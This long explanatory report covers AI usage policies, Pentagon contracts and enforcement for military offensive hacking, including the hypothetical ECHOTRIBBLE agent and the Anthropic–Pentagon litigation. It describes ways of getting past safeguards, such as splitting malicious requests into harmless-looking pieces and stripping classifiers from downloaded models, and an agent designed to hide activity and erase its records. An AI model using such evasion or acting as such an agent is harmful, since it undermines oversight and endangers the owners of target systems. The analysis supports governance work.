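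Judgment is harder to test than either of these. According to Bot Mutiny, William Marcellino, who studies military AI at the RAND Corporation, told Biddle that public AI technology lacks the deep knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognize a bad idea. Marcellino thought there was a real chance that a powerful system with a goal and poorly built scaffolding would pursue the goal in a way its operators had not intended. This is an expert's opinion, not a measurement, but a high score on a cyber range would do little to refute it, because a simulated network has no hospital or power company for the model to damage by mistake.

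## What do AI companies' usage policies say about military hacking?

Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid ordinary customers from using their models to break into other people's computers, and neither makes a standing exception for armed forces. A tool like ECHOTRIBBLE would therefore break either company's standard rules, although both companies can relax this rule for a particular government customer. Google, xAI and Meta have published less specific rules, and some open-weight models come with almost no restrictions on use.

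Customers accept a usage policy when they sign up for a hosted model. For a model they download, the license does the same job.

### Anthropic's rules

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on November 12, 2026. It applies to Anthropic's direct customers, companies that access Claude through a cloud provider, and end users of products built on Claude. If a contractor built Claude into an Army tool, both the contractor and the soldiers using the tool would have to follow the policy.

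The policy does not shut out the military as such. Anthropic writes that its prohibitions do not "categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business", so an Army office could use Claude to summarize reports on the same terms as a bank. What matters is the use, and a whole section deals with computer intrusion. Among other things, customers may not use Claude to:

- find or exploit weaknesses in a system without its owner's authorization
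- gain unauthorized access to a system, or extra privileges within it
- create automated tools "designed to compromise multiple systems at scale" without authorization
- bypass passwords, protective software or monitoring tools without authorization
- create or distribute malware (malicious software)
- carry out denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working

Most of these rules depend on the owner's consent, regardless of the law in the attacker's country. A US commander may have legal authority to disable an enemy's server, but the operation would still break the policy because the enemy has not agreed to it. The rules still allow many defensive uses. The Pentagon can authorize work on its own network, so the agents that Task Force Lexington builds to hunt for intruders there would not break this section.

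The section is less clear about suppliers that use Claude only to write the tool. It exempts lawful tool development "conducted on systems you own or operate". Read literally, this would let a contractor build and test an attack tool in its own laboratory. But the ban on automated tools concerns what a tool is designed to do, so a tool designed for use on foreign networks would seem to break it wherever the engineers wrote the code. The stricter reading fits the section's purpose better, though the text is ambiguous.

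Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which adjusts the automatic safeguards that would otherwise block some of their requests. The rules still apply to participants, so a security firm in the program needs permission from the owner of any system it attacks.

Other sections of the policy could apply, depending on the target. One forbids disrupting critical infrastructure such as power grids and telecommunication networks. It also bars interference with "military bases and related infrastructure" without specifying whose. That wording covers an adversary's bases, which are an obvious target for ARCYBER, though Anthropic may have been thinking of attacks on American ones.

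The weapons section is harder to apply. It forbids customers to develop or modify weapons, or to develop or operate software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement". But it does not define a weapon, and its examples, such as explosives, armed drones and systems that deliver "lethal or destructive force", are mostly physical. Biddle describes ECHOTRIBBLE as a plan to turn agents into autonomous weapons, but Anthropic may read its own policy differently. The section probably does not cover software that deletes files, though it might cover software that makes a turbine tear itself apart. This hardly matters for an ordinary customer, because the intrusion section forbids both, but it could matter a good deal to a government customer whose contract lifted the ban on intrusion and kept the ban on weapons.

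The surveillance rules are also broad. They forbid tracking a person "or their property" without consent, including through online activity, and list battlefield management as one example. An agent that searched a network for a particular officer's iPad would arguably break these rules, but one that looked for any server of a certain type probably would not.

The new version also has rules for physical equipment that acts on Claude's output without a person's approval. If the equipment could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it at any time, and it must stop or go into a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. ECHOTRIBBLE's requirements are nearly the opposite, since its agents are supposed to contact the Army as little as possible. But Anthropic's rules cover equipment such as vehicles, machinery and industrial plants. For agents that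 act only on computers, the policy has no equivalent rules and just makes users responsible for whatever their agents do. Anthropic presumably saw no need to require a way to stop autonomous hacking tools because it had already forbidden them.

### Anthropic's exceptions for governments

Anthropic can sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt these restrictions to the customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the contract's limits and safeguards adequate. The policy leaves that judgment to Anthropic alone and doesn't list any prohibition that a contract has to keep. In its negotiations with the Pentagon, the company has refused to allow mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but the exceptions clause doesn't mention either one.

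Under the terms Anthropic offers to federal buyers through the reseller Carahsoft, the customer and its users must comply with the usage policy when using the services, so being part of the government does not by itself exempt an agency. An Army office that bought Claude this way would have no more right to hack with it than a private company.

The clause also leaves unclear whether it covers contractors. It refers to governmental customers, but the company that won the ECHOTRIBBLE bid may well be a private firm. A contract with the Army could presumably cover the Army's suppliers too. Without that wording, a supplier would be an ordinary customer even while working on an Army order.

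### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20, 2026, and cover the same matters much more briefly. One line forbids "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property", including malicious or abusive cyber activity. Another forbids "weapons development, procurement, or use", whether the weapons are conventional, chemical, biological or nuclear. OpenAI doesn't define a weapon either. A separate section forbids monitoring or profiling people's private information without authorization.

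OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic about who needs permission. It must review and approve any use for national security or intelligence purposes. That would include an agent that only defended the Army's own network, which Anthropic's intrusion rules would allow without any special arrangement.

The policy also bars customers from automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and the sensitive areas include national security and critical infrastructure. An action is high-stakes if it materially affects someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or other important interests. Disabling a hospital's server would almost certainly qualify, though disabling one soldier's tablet might not, and an agent with "minimal human oversight" might fail to distinguish between them.

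Some of the systems described by Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, might need a further approval. OpenAI requires one for platforms that give third parties direct access to its models, a category that excludes products with a model built in. A system that lets military operators choose among several models could be such a platform, but a finished hacking tool probably isn't one.

OpenAI grants exceptions case by case to what it calls "specific partners". A contractor could be a partner in its own right. OpenAI considers who the partner is, what the partner wants to do, what safeguards apply and what commitments the partner will make. Each exception covers only that partner, use and set of conditions, so approval to defend a network would not extend to attacking one.

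Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI publishes some limits that apply even to approved customers. These customers must preserve human judgment and accountability over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force. They may not use the models for mass domestic surveillance or to evade legal obligations, oversight or accountability. OpenAI bases these limits on a separate set of principles for national security partnerships.

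None of this rules out offensive hacking. Whether ECHOTRIBBLE could meet the requirement of human judgment would depend largely on how specific its triggers are. OpenAI could more easily conclude that a person had made the important decision if an officer had named the exact target.

### Google, xAI and the open-weight licenses

The December 2024 version of Google's prohibited use policy for generative AI bans malware, phishing and the disruption of other people's infrastructure or services. It also bans tracking people without their consent, but it has no section on weapons. Google may make exceptions where the benefit to the public substantially outweighs the harm. A defense ministry could easily argue that it qualifies, although the exception is not specific to governments.

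xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 was shorter still. Apart from a ban on developing weapons of mass destruction, it relied largely on general duties to obey the law and not to harm people. A rule of this kind could treat the Army very differently from Anthropic's. An attack that US law authorized might comply with a duty to obey the law, even though the owner of the target had never consented. Either company may have revised its text since those versions.

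Meta's main rules for outside developers come with the license for its open-weight Llama models. The license for Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, bans military use, warfare and espionage, along with malicious code and anything else that could disable a computer system. This is the clearest written prohibition of the five companies, since it names the military directly. But Meta has made an exception for US defense agencies and their contractors.

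Other American open-weight models carry fewer conditions. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 license, a standard open-source license that doesn't restrict what the models are used for. In a short policy published with them, OpenAI asks users only to comply with the law. Google attached its own list of prohibited uses to its Gemma models, at least up to Gemma 3.

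A company that wanted to build ECHOTRIBBLE on OpenAI's hosted models would need OpenAI's approval, but it could build the same tool on gpt-oss without approval. OpenAI keeps its strongest models on its own servers, which partly explains the difference.

### How the rules changed

OpenAI had a general ban on "military and warfare" uses until January 10, 2024, when it removed those words from its usage policy. In its changelog, the company described the update as an effort to be clearer and more specific, and did not mention the military. The Intercept noticed the deletion within days. OpenAI said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a project with DARPA to secure widely used software, and that it still prohibited weapons development and the destruction of property.

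Anthropic made its first published exceptions in the same year, 2024. Its *Expanding access to Claude for government* described contracts that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as fighting human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of possible military action. The other restrictions, including the one on malicious cyber operations, stayed in force, so the exceptions did not allow military hacking.

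Meta followed in November 2024 by opening Llama to US defense agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It had made the pledge after employees protested against a Pentagon project. Google argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. The pledge had governed what Google itself would build, so dropping it gave customers no new rights, but it removed the most obvious reason for Google to turn down a program like ECHOTRIBBLE.

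The rules for ordinary customers have meanwhile become more detailed. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy covered hacking in a few lines of its section on privacy and identity. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a separate section on attacks against computers, networks and infrastructure, citing the risk that new AI agents could help with large-scale abuse, malware and cyber attacks. That section took effect on September 15, 2025, around the time the company detected the Chinese group using Claude to break into organizations.

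The latest revision has more to do with physical weapons. Anthropic wrote in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on October 8, that most of the changes clarified existing rules and that it had drawn on a year of misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. The policy now states that the weapons ban covers software, components and the arming of autonomous vehicles. Anthropic had found several attempts to use Claude to develop software for guiding or controlling weapons, according to *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家's summary of a report in The Verge.

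OpenAI's wording on weapons and cyber activity has changed less, and the same phrases appear in an earlier version of its *Usage Policies*. The October 2025 policy already required approval for national security work, according to ConductAtlas' *Usage Policies*, a page on a website that tracks companies' terms. The latest version sets out how approval works and what even approved customers may not do. OpenAI announced it on October 21, 2026, two days after Biddle's article appeared. The timing is probably a coincidence, since the changelog describes the national security changes as incorporating existing principles and companies rarely rewrite a whole policy in two days.

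Anthropic's practice seems to have changed more than its written policy. In the February 2026 *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive listed cyber operations among the ways the Pentagon and other security agencies were using Claude (Amodei, 2026). "Cyber operations" can mean defense alone, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic had waived its ban on intrusion. But Anthropic reportedly told Politico that spring that it was open to offensive uses of Mythos, which would make little sense if it considered the ban binding on every customer.

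### Four things the Army wants the tool to do

Biddle's documents and CFIC's slides describe a tool that enters systems without permission, copies itself to other devices, hides its activity and disables a target. The table shows how Anthropic's and OpenAI's current policies apply to each function. "Ordinary customer" includes a government agency or contractor with no special agreement.

| Function | Anthropic: ordinary customer | OpenAI: ordinary customer | Anthropic: government contract | OpenAI: approved government use |
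|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a system without permission | No. The policy names it. | No. It is a "breach" of another's system. | Yes, if the contract allows it. | Yes, if the approval covers it. |
| Making copies on other devices | No, as malware. Three devices may not count as "at scale". | No, as part of the breach. No separate rule. | Yes, if the contract allows it. | Yes, if the approval covers it. |
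| Hiding activity | No, if it bypasses monitoring tools. Silent on self-deletion. | Silent on hiding as such. No, as part of the breach. | Yes, if the contract allows it. | Yes, but not to evade oversight or accountability. |
| Disabling a target | No. Extra bans cover critical infrastructure and military bases. | No. It is "destruction" or "compromise". | Yes, if the contract allows it. The weapons ban may need a separate waiver. | Yes, if people keep judgment over high-stakes decisions. |

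The gaps in the policies' wording make almost no difference for an ordinary customer. Neither company has a rule against software that deletes itself, but using any tool to break into someone's network already violates both policies.

The gaps matter more once a company has agreed to serve a government customer. Permission to gain access to a foreign network does not obviously include permission to release software that spreads through it, and a contract that waived only the rule on access would leave Anthropic's ban on malware in force. Anyone drafting an exception for ECHOTRIBBLE would have to consider each function separately and decide what happens if the tool copies itself onto a machine that nobody meant to target.

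Self-deletion could be a particular problem under OpenAI's policy, which bans evading oversight. Hiding from an adversary is a normal part of espionage, and nothing in the policy suggests that OpenAI would object to it in an approved operation. But if the agent also erased the only record of what it had done, the Army's lawyers and Congress would have trouble reviewing the operation. The ban seems to be about a customer's intentions, so an accidental loss of records might not violate it. Requiring logs on the Army's side would avoid the problem, but the agent would then have to report back more than the Army appears to want.

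The other companies' terms have similar rules for ordinary customers, in less detail. Google's bans on malware and disruption would prohibit most of what the tool does. Llama's license forbids ordinary users all four functions because they serve a military purpose, but Meta's exception lets the Army and its contractors use the model. The tool could use gpt-oss for all four functions, as far as the law allows.

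The policies also restrict distillation, which means training a small model on a larger model's output to give it some of the larger model's skill. A supplier might do this with a frontier model if it needed a small model for isolated devices. Anthropic forbids customers to train AI models on Claude's output without its authorization. OpenAI's ban is narrower, covering models meant as alternatives to, or substitutes for, its own. A small model that can only navigate networks might not be a substitute for ChatGPT, but a supplier would be unwise to rely on that argument without asking OpenAI.

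### Can exceptions empty the rule?

The companies defend their exceptions by arguing that some dangerous uses are also valuable. Anthropic describes its policy as a balance between beneficial uses and potential harms. OpenAI writes that some prohibited uses benefit society with the right safeguards, and that it supports national security work that strengthens democratic governance. Amodei goes further, calling it existentially important to use AI to defend the United States and other democracies. If he is right, a ban on all military hacking would leave democracies weaker than opponents who follow no such rule. Allowing every government to use the models for hacking would be worse, though, because many governments hack to spy on journalists and dissidents. Case-by-case approval lets a company choose which governments to allow.

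In an analysis of Anthropic's policy, ConductAtlas objects that the published bans may not apply to government customers at all, and that nothing requires the company to disclose the exceptions it makes. The policy's text supports this objection, since Anthropic could allow a military agency to hack with Claude without changing the public policy. ConductAtlas also calls such agreements "secret deals", which is less fair because Anthropic publicly described its 2024 exceptions, though it didn't have to.

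Much of the same criticism applies to OpenAI's policy. OpenAI doesn't promise to publish its approvals either, and phrases like "appropriate human judgment" leave a lot of room for interpretation by the people who apply them. But OpenAI does publish limits that apply to every customer, so a reporter who learned the terms of an approval could check them against those limits.

The objection is weaker if it means that the rules have no effect. They still apply to anyone who hasn't been granted an exception, including criminals and foreign intelligence services, and they give the company grounds to close an account. Some evidence also suggests that they have constrained the US government. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* summarizes a Semafor report that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's limits on surveillance, and that the Trump administration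 was annoyed. The agencies would have had little reason to complain if they could get an exception whenever they asked.

That episode concerned surveillance, on which Anthropic has been unusually firm. It has been more flexible about hacking, so its ban on intrusion is probably a weaker obstacle to ECHOTRIBBLE than the wording suggests. A government customer's contract determines how it may use the models.

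## What do the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies allow?

The Pentagon's known agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI let it use their models for any lawful purpose, with a few conditions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Those terms would probably cover offensive hacking that US law permits. Anthropic had also allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations. But it refused to drop two restrictions on other uses, and in March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Claude from its systems. The exclusion was still in force in late November, so ECHOTRIBBLE's contractor could not lawfully build Claude into the tool without an exemption.

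### How a contract changes a usage policy

Because a usage policy is part of a contract, a company and a customer can agree on different terms. They can allow more uses by waiving a prohibition or replacing the public policy with a separate one, or allow fewer by limiting the model to certain networks, tasks or users. An "any lawful use" clause removes the supplier's objection to a hacking mission, but the military still needs legal authority to carry it out.

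Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed much more than its public policy. The military had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms since March 2025. Those companies agreed to a usage policy written for Pentagon work. By January 2026 that policy "permitted activities including analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations" and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

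This evidence, which the government did not dispute, shows that Anthropic had waived its ban on intrusion for these customers. Amodei's public statement about "cyber operations" had left that unclear. A contractor on one of the covered platforms could probably have used Claude in an authorized hacking mission. The full text of the policy is not public, so it is unclear whether the waiver covered software that attacks with almost no human oversight.

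### The 2025 awards

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made four awards in 2025, one to OpenAI in June and one each to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Each allowed the government to spend up to $200 million, but the Pentagon committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at the start.

The contracts' stated purposes were broad. OpenAI was to build prototypes for both "warfighting" and office work. According to the California court, Anthropic's two-year agreement was to "integrate and optimize AI capabilities" across the department. In its July announcement, the Pentagon mentioned AI agents for a variety of missions. The only cyber work OpenAI named in its own announcement was defensive, and the company said every use had to comply with its usage policies. The awards show that the Pentagon was paying for frontier models and agents, but not that it was paying these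 companies for hacking tools.

OpenAI's work was estimated to finish in July 2026, so it should be over unless the Pentagon extended it. Anthropic's agreement would have run until the summer of 2027, but the Pentagon canceled its contracts with the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the court case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Google and xAI have since made further agreements with the Pentagon. None of the four original contracts is public in full.

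### The demand for "any lawful use"

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available to the department, its contractors and subcontractors "for all lawful uses". Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes growing tension in late 2025 between the Pentagon and AI developers in general over how far a contract may limit the use of an AI system.

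On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all of the department's AI contracts. In his AI strategy for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, he gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". The order appeared under a heading that called for "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism".

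The 180 days ended in early July, three months before ARCYBER's partners chose a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE, so the resulting contract should contain the clause if it includes AI services. But officials may not have met the deadline in every case, and the Army has not published the contract.

The wording does not specify who decides whether a use is lawful. In practice, the military's own lawyers will usually decide, especially in secret operations that no court reviews. A supplier that would disagree with their interpretation of the law might never learn that the operation took place.

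### Anthropic's two red lines

Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept two, on "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare"; neither was on hacking. News reports often describe the second as a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which could easily include ECHOTRIBBLE, but the word "lethal" in the court papers makes it narrower. An agent that disables a laptop kills nobody, so the restriction probably wouldn't forbid it. An agent that shut down a hospital's power would be a much harder case.

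Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 2025 to March 2026. On February 24, Amodei met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential to it. Anthropic refused on February 26.

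### The case for each side

The Pentagon argues that if Anthropic's executives can forbid a lawful use, they take over part of a military decision without being accountable for the result. Voters elect the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance, and military officers answer to both, but voters can't remove Anthropic's executives.

A ban on "mass surveillance" is also hard to apply in practice, because the term has no sharp boundary and an officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for a supplier's lawyers to interpret it. Michael stated in court papers that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize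 the government and turn down its business. But he objects to a supplier providing critical technology while keeping control over lawful military uses of it, because commanders then can't be sure what they may do with the product.

Amodei told Michael that Anthropic based its proposed limits on its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not on a judgment of how the military runs operations. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. A lawful operation can still depend on a model that isn't good enough for it.

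Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, "lawful" is a poor test, because it permits whatever Congress has not yet thought about. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and said Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation. The Pentagon cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned one use of Claude, but it identified no attempt to stop that use, and Amodei later confirmed that the company did not object to it.

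The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about whether a company can remain a supplier while forbidding some lawful uses of its models. Both accept that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers and that Anthropic may decline to be one. The Pentagon's argument is strongest when a model is already part of a system in use and would take months to replace, while Anthropic's is strongest when the model is unreliable or the law has an obvious gap. The question for the courts became whether a company that refuses to allow such uses is a security risk, and neither argument shows that it is.

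### The orders against Anthropic

On February 27, about an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies like the Pentagon. Soon afterwards Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) pointed out in an early ruling that this statement, taken literally, meant a company could no longer be a defense contractor if it used Claude for its customer service chatbot.

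The formal decision came on March 3 and relied on two laws. Section 3252 of the law on the armed forces lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. The government had never before designated an American company under that section. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the government's purchases of information technology more generally. Days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by early September, and to write the ban into current and future defense contracts.

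The four actions have fared differently in court:

| Action | Effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to federal agencies | Ended agencies' use of Anthropic's technology | A California court found it to be unlawful retaliation. |
| Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic | Barred military contractors from any dealings with the company | The same court found it unlawful. The government conceded that it had no basis in statute. |
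| Designation under section 3252 | Excluded Anthropic from contracts for national security systems | The same court found it unlawful. |
| Designation under the 2018 act | Excludes Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | In force. An appeals court upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. |

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to sue twice because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 act. It filed both cases on March 9, and the first rulings were opposite. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions on March 26, although she did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, in an order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges weighed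 a fairly limited financial risk to one company against having courts manage the Pentagon's purchases of vital AI during a war.

In her final ruling, on August 27, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no fair chance to respond. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms does not fit that description. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the risk assessment himself, although the rules assign it to the under secretary for intelligence.

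The government's reasons also changed during the case. It first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. After Anthropic presented evidence that it could not access models on the Pentagon's systems, the government argued that the company might tamper with a future version. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that national security was probably a pretext.

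The D.C. Circuit decided the other way on September 25, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The 2018 act defines the risk more broadly. It refers to "any person" rather than an adversary, and includes someone who may "otherwise manipulate" how a product works. The majority read "manipulate" as skillfully arranging or controlling something, which doesn't require a bad motive. What mattered to the majority was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

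Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the act for "nefarious actors" who use deception. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, fears that the government could now use the law to pressure suppliers in ordinary contract disputes. CCIA has an interest in the matter because its members sell to the government, but the majority's reasoning seems to apply to any company with similar terms.

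The difference in wording explains only part of the disagreement, since Lin found that the government had violated the Constitution and the D.C. Circuit held that Hegseth had not. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

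The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. Even if Morse is right, a rehearing would not by itself lift the designation, because the court has so far refused to suspend it.

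### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and published a few of the clauses. One lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". Another keeps the models from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". After criticism, OpenAI added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals".

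These terms cover the same subjects as Anthropic's red lines but restrict the Pentagon less. The weapons clause depends partly on the department's own policy, so where the policy doesn't require human control, the clause doesn't either. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safety measures "safety theater". OpenAI replied to such criticism that its models would run only in the cloud, with its safeguards in place, and not on devices in the field. It also said that the agreement did not cover the NSA or the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies.

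xAI had accepted "all lawful use" on classified systems by late February, according to press reports. Google reportedly followed in April. Its agreement is said to state that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but also that Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. If the reports are accurate, Google recorded an objection to some uses without gaining any power to prevent them.

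In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The companies included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. Anthropic was not among them. Some of these companies mainly supply chips or cloud services and may not provide a frontier model, but the agreements still give a classified program like ECHOTRIBBLE several suppliers to choose from.

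The published clauses don't mention offensive hacking. The public has not seen the full text of any of the classified agreements, and most of the other terms remain secret, including what contractors must do and what happens if a company believes the Pentagon has broken a condition. OpenAI chose which parts of its contract to publish, so the unpublished parts could add limits or weaken the ones the company described.

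### Could ECHOTRIBBLE's contractor use Claude today?

The contractor could not lawfully put Claude inside the tool without an exemption, even as a private company. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's finding that integrating Claude into the department's systems is a risk, whether done "by the Department or its contractors". Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) also describes the ruling as supporting limits on contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work.

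Lin's ruling does not change this, because she could decide only on the section 3252 designation and the February 27 orders. In early September, after her ruling, Michael posted that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk for the department and the defense industry, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

The answer is less clear if the contractor's engineers used Claude only to help write the code. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from a law firm's website, the Justice Department told Lin's court that the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system. It also said that the Pentagon could forbid such use separately. Lin has since found that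 designation unlawful, and the Justice Department's concession may not hold for the designation still in force.

A cautious company would probably not take the risk. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. That goes further than the Pentagon, which has not barred contractors from using Claude in work for other customers. ECHOTRIBBLE's winning bidder could still use Claude for a bank's software, for instance.

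The Army buys the tool through CFIC's agreement with ARCYBER, which is outside most ordinary purchasing rules. A lawyer could argue that the 2018 act doesn't apply to the agreement because the act covers only ordinary procurement. This argument would be unlikely to help the contractor, because the Army could write the exclusion into its agreement.

An exemption is more realistic. The Pentagon's March instructions reportedly allowed exceptions for critical missions with no good alternative, and the NSA was working with Anthropic's Mythos model despite the designation. But ARCYBER would have to explain why OpenAI's or Google's models would be inadequate, which would be difficult now that both are available for classified work.

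Even if the designation ended, the contractor would need Anthropic's consent to use its models for intrusion. The policy that permitted offensive cyber operations applied to particular Pentagon platforms, and the Pentagon has canceled its contracts with the company. Under an ordinary license, the contractor would be bound by the public usage policy, which bans intrusion. Anthropic has been willing to waive that ban before, so a new agreement is quite possible if the two sides resolve their dispute.

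### Could it use a rival's model for offensive hacking?

"Any lawful use" terms would let the Army use a rival's model for offensive hacking, as long as the operation was lawful. OpenAI's published conditions concern domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Disabling a foreign military computer is not domestic surveillance, and the weapons clause would apply to an agent like ECHOTRIBBLE's only if military rules count it as an autonomous weapon.

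The contractor can't assume it has the same rights as the Army. In its talks with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted "all lawful uses" to cover contractors and subcontractors as well as the department. If the agreements with OpenAI and Google have such wording, the contractor could build on their models under the Pentagon's terms. If not, it would be an ordinary customer, and OpenAI's ordinary customers need approval for any national security work.

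OpenAI's delivery terms could be a bigger obstacle than its usage rules. If ECHOTRIBBLE needs a model that runs on the target device, a cloud-only agreement would not provide one, even for a lawful mission. The contractor would have to negotiate different terms or choose an open-weight model.

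## Can an AI company detect or stop a military use it forbids?

An AI company can often detect and stop forbidden hacking while the model runs on servers the company can monitor. It may see nothing on a classified military network, and Anthropic has told the courts that it cannot switch Claude off there. A company has even less control over a model that someone has downloaded, or over a finished tool that runs without the model.

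Companies have six main ways to enforce their rules. The table shows what each one needs and how well it works in four settings where a military customer might use a model.

| Method | What the company needs | Classified network | Cloud reseller | Subcontractor | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Nothing once the model is in use | Works, unless the customer gets a version that refuses less | Works | Works | Works until someone retrains the model |
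| Classifiers that block requests | Software that reads each request and reply | Only if the customer lets the software run | Usually works | Works, but may not show who the end user is | The user can leave them out |
| Vetting customers | Proof of identity and purpose | Only before delivery | Works if the customer links its accounts | Fails if the contractor passes access on | Fails if anyone can download the model |
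| Monitoring accounts | Records kept over time | Not without access to the network | Depends on data sharing | Shows the contractor's account, not always its users | No |
| Auditing under a contract | Logs, and inspectors allowed to read them | Only with the customer's consent | Needs the reseller's help | Needs terms that bind the subcontractor | Very hard |
| Ending service | Control of the account or server | Not for Claude | Works | Works on the contractor's account | No |

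### Refusals and classifiers

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests. This tendency is part of the model's parameters, so it remains wherever the model runs, including on an isolated network. But the model has only the text it receives to go on. A request to break into a server looks much the same whether or not the owner agreed to it, and a soldier could truthfully tell the model that the operation was lawful.

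Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations the company disrupted, gives a rough idea of how reliable refusals are. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spyware. It did worse when the user split the work into small, harmless-looking jobs. A contractor writing ECHOTRIBBLE would produce many such jobs without trying to hide anything, because software that lists the devices on a network or copies files between them has many ordinary uses.

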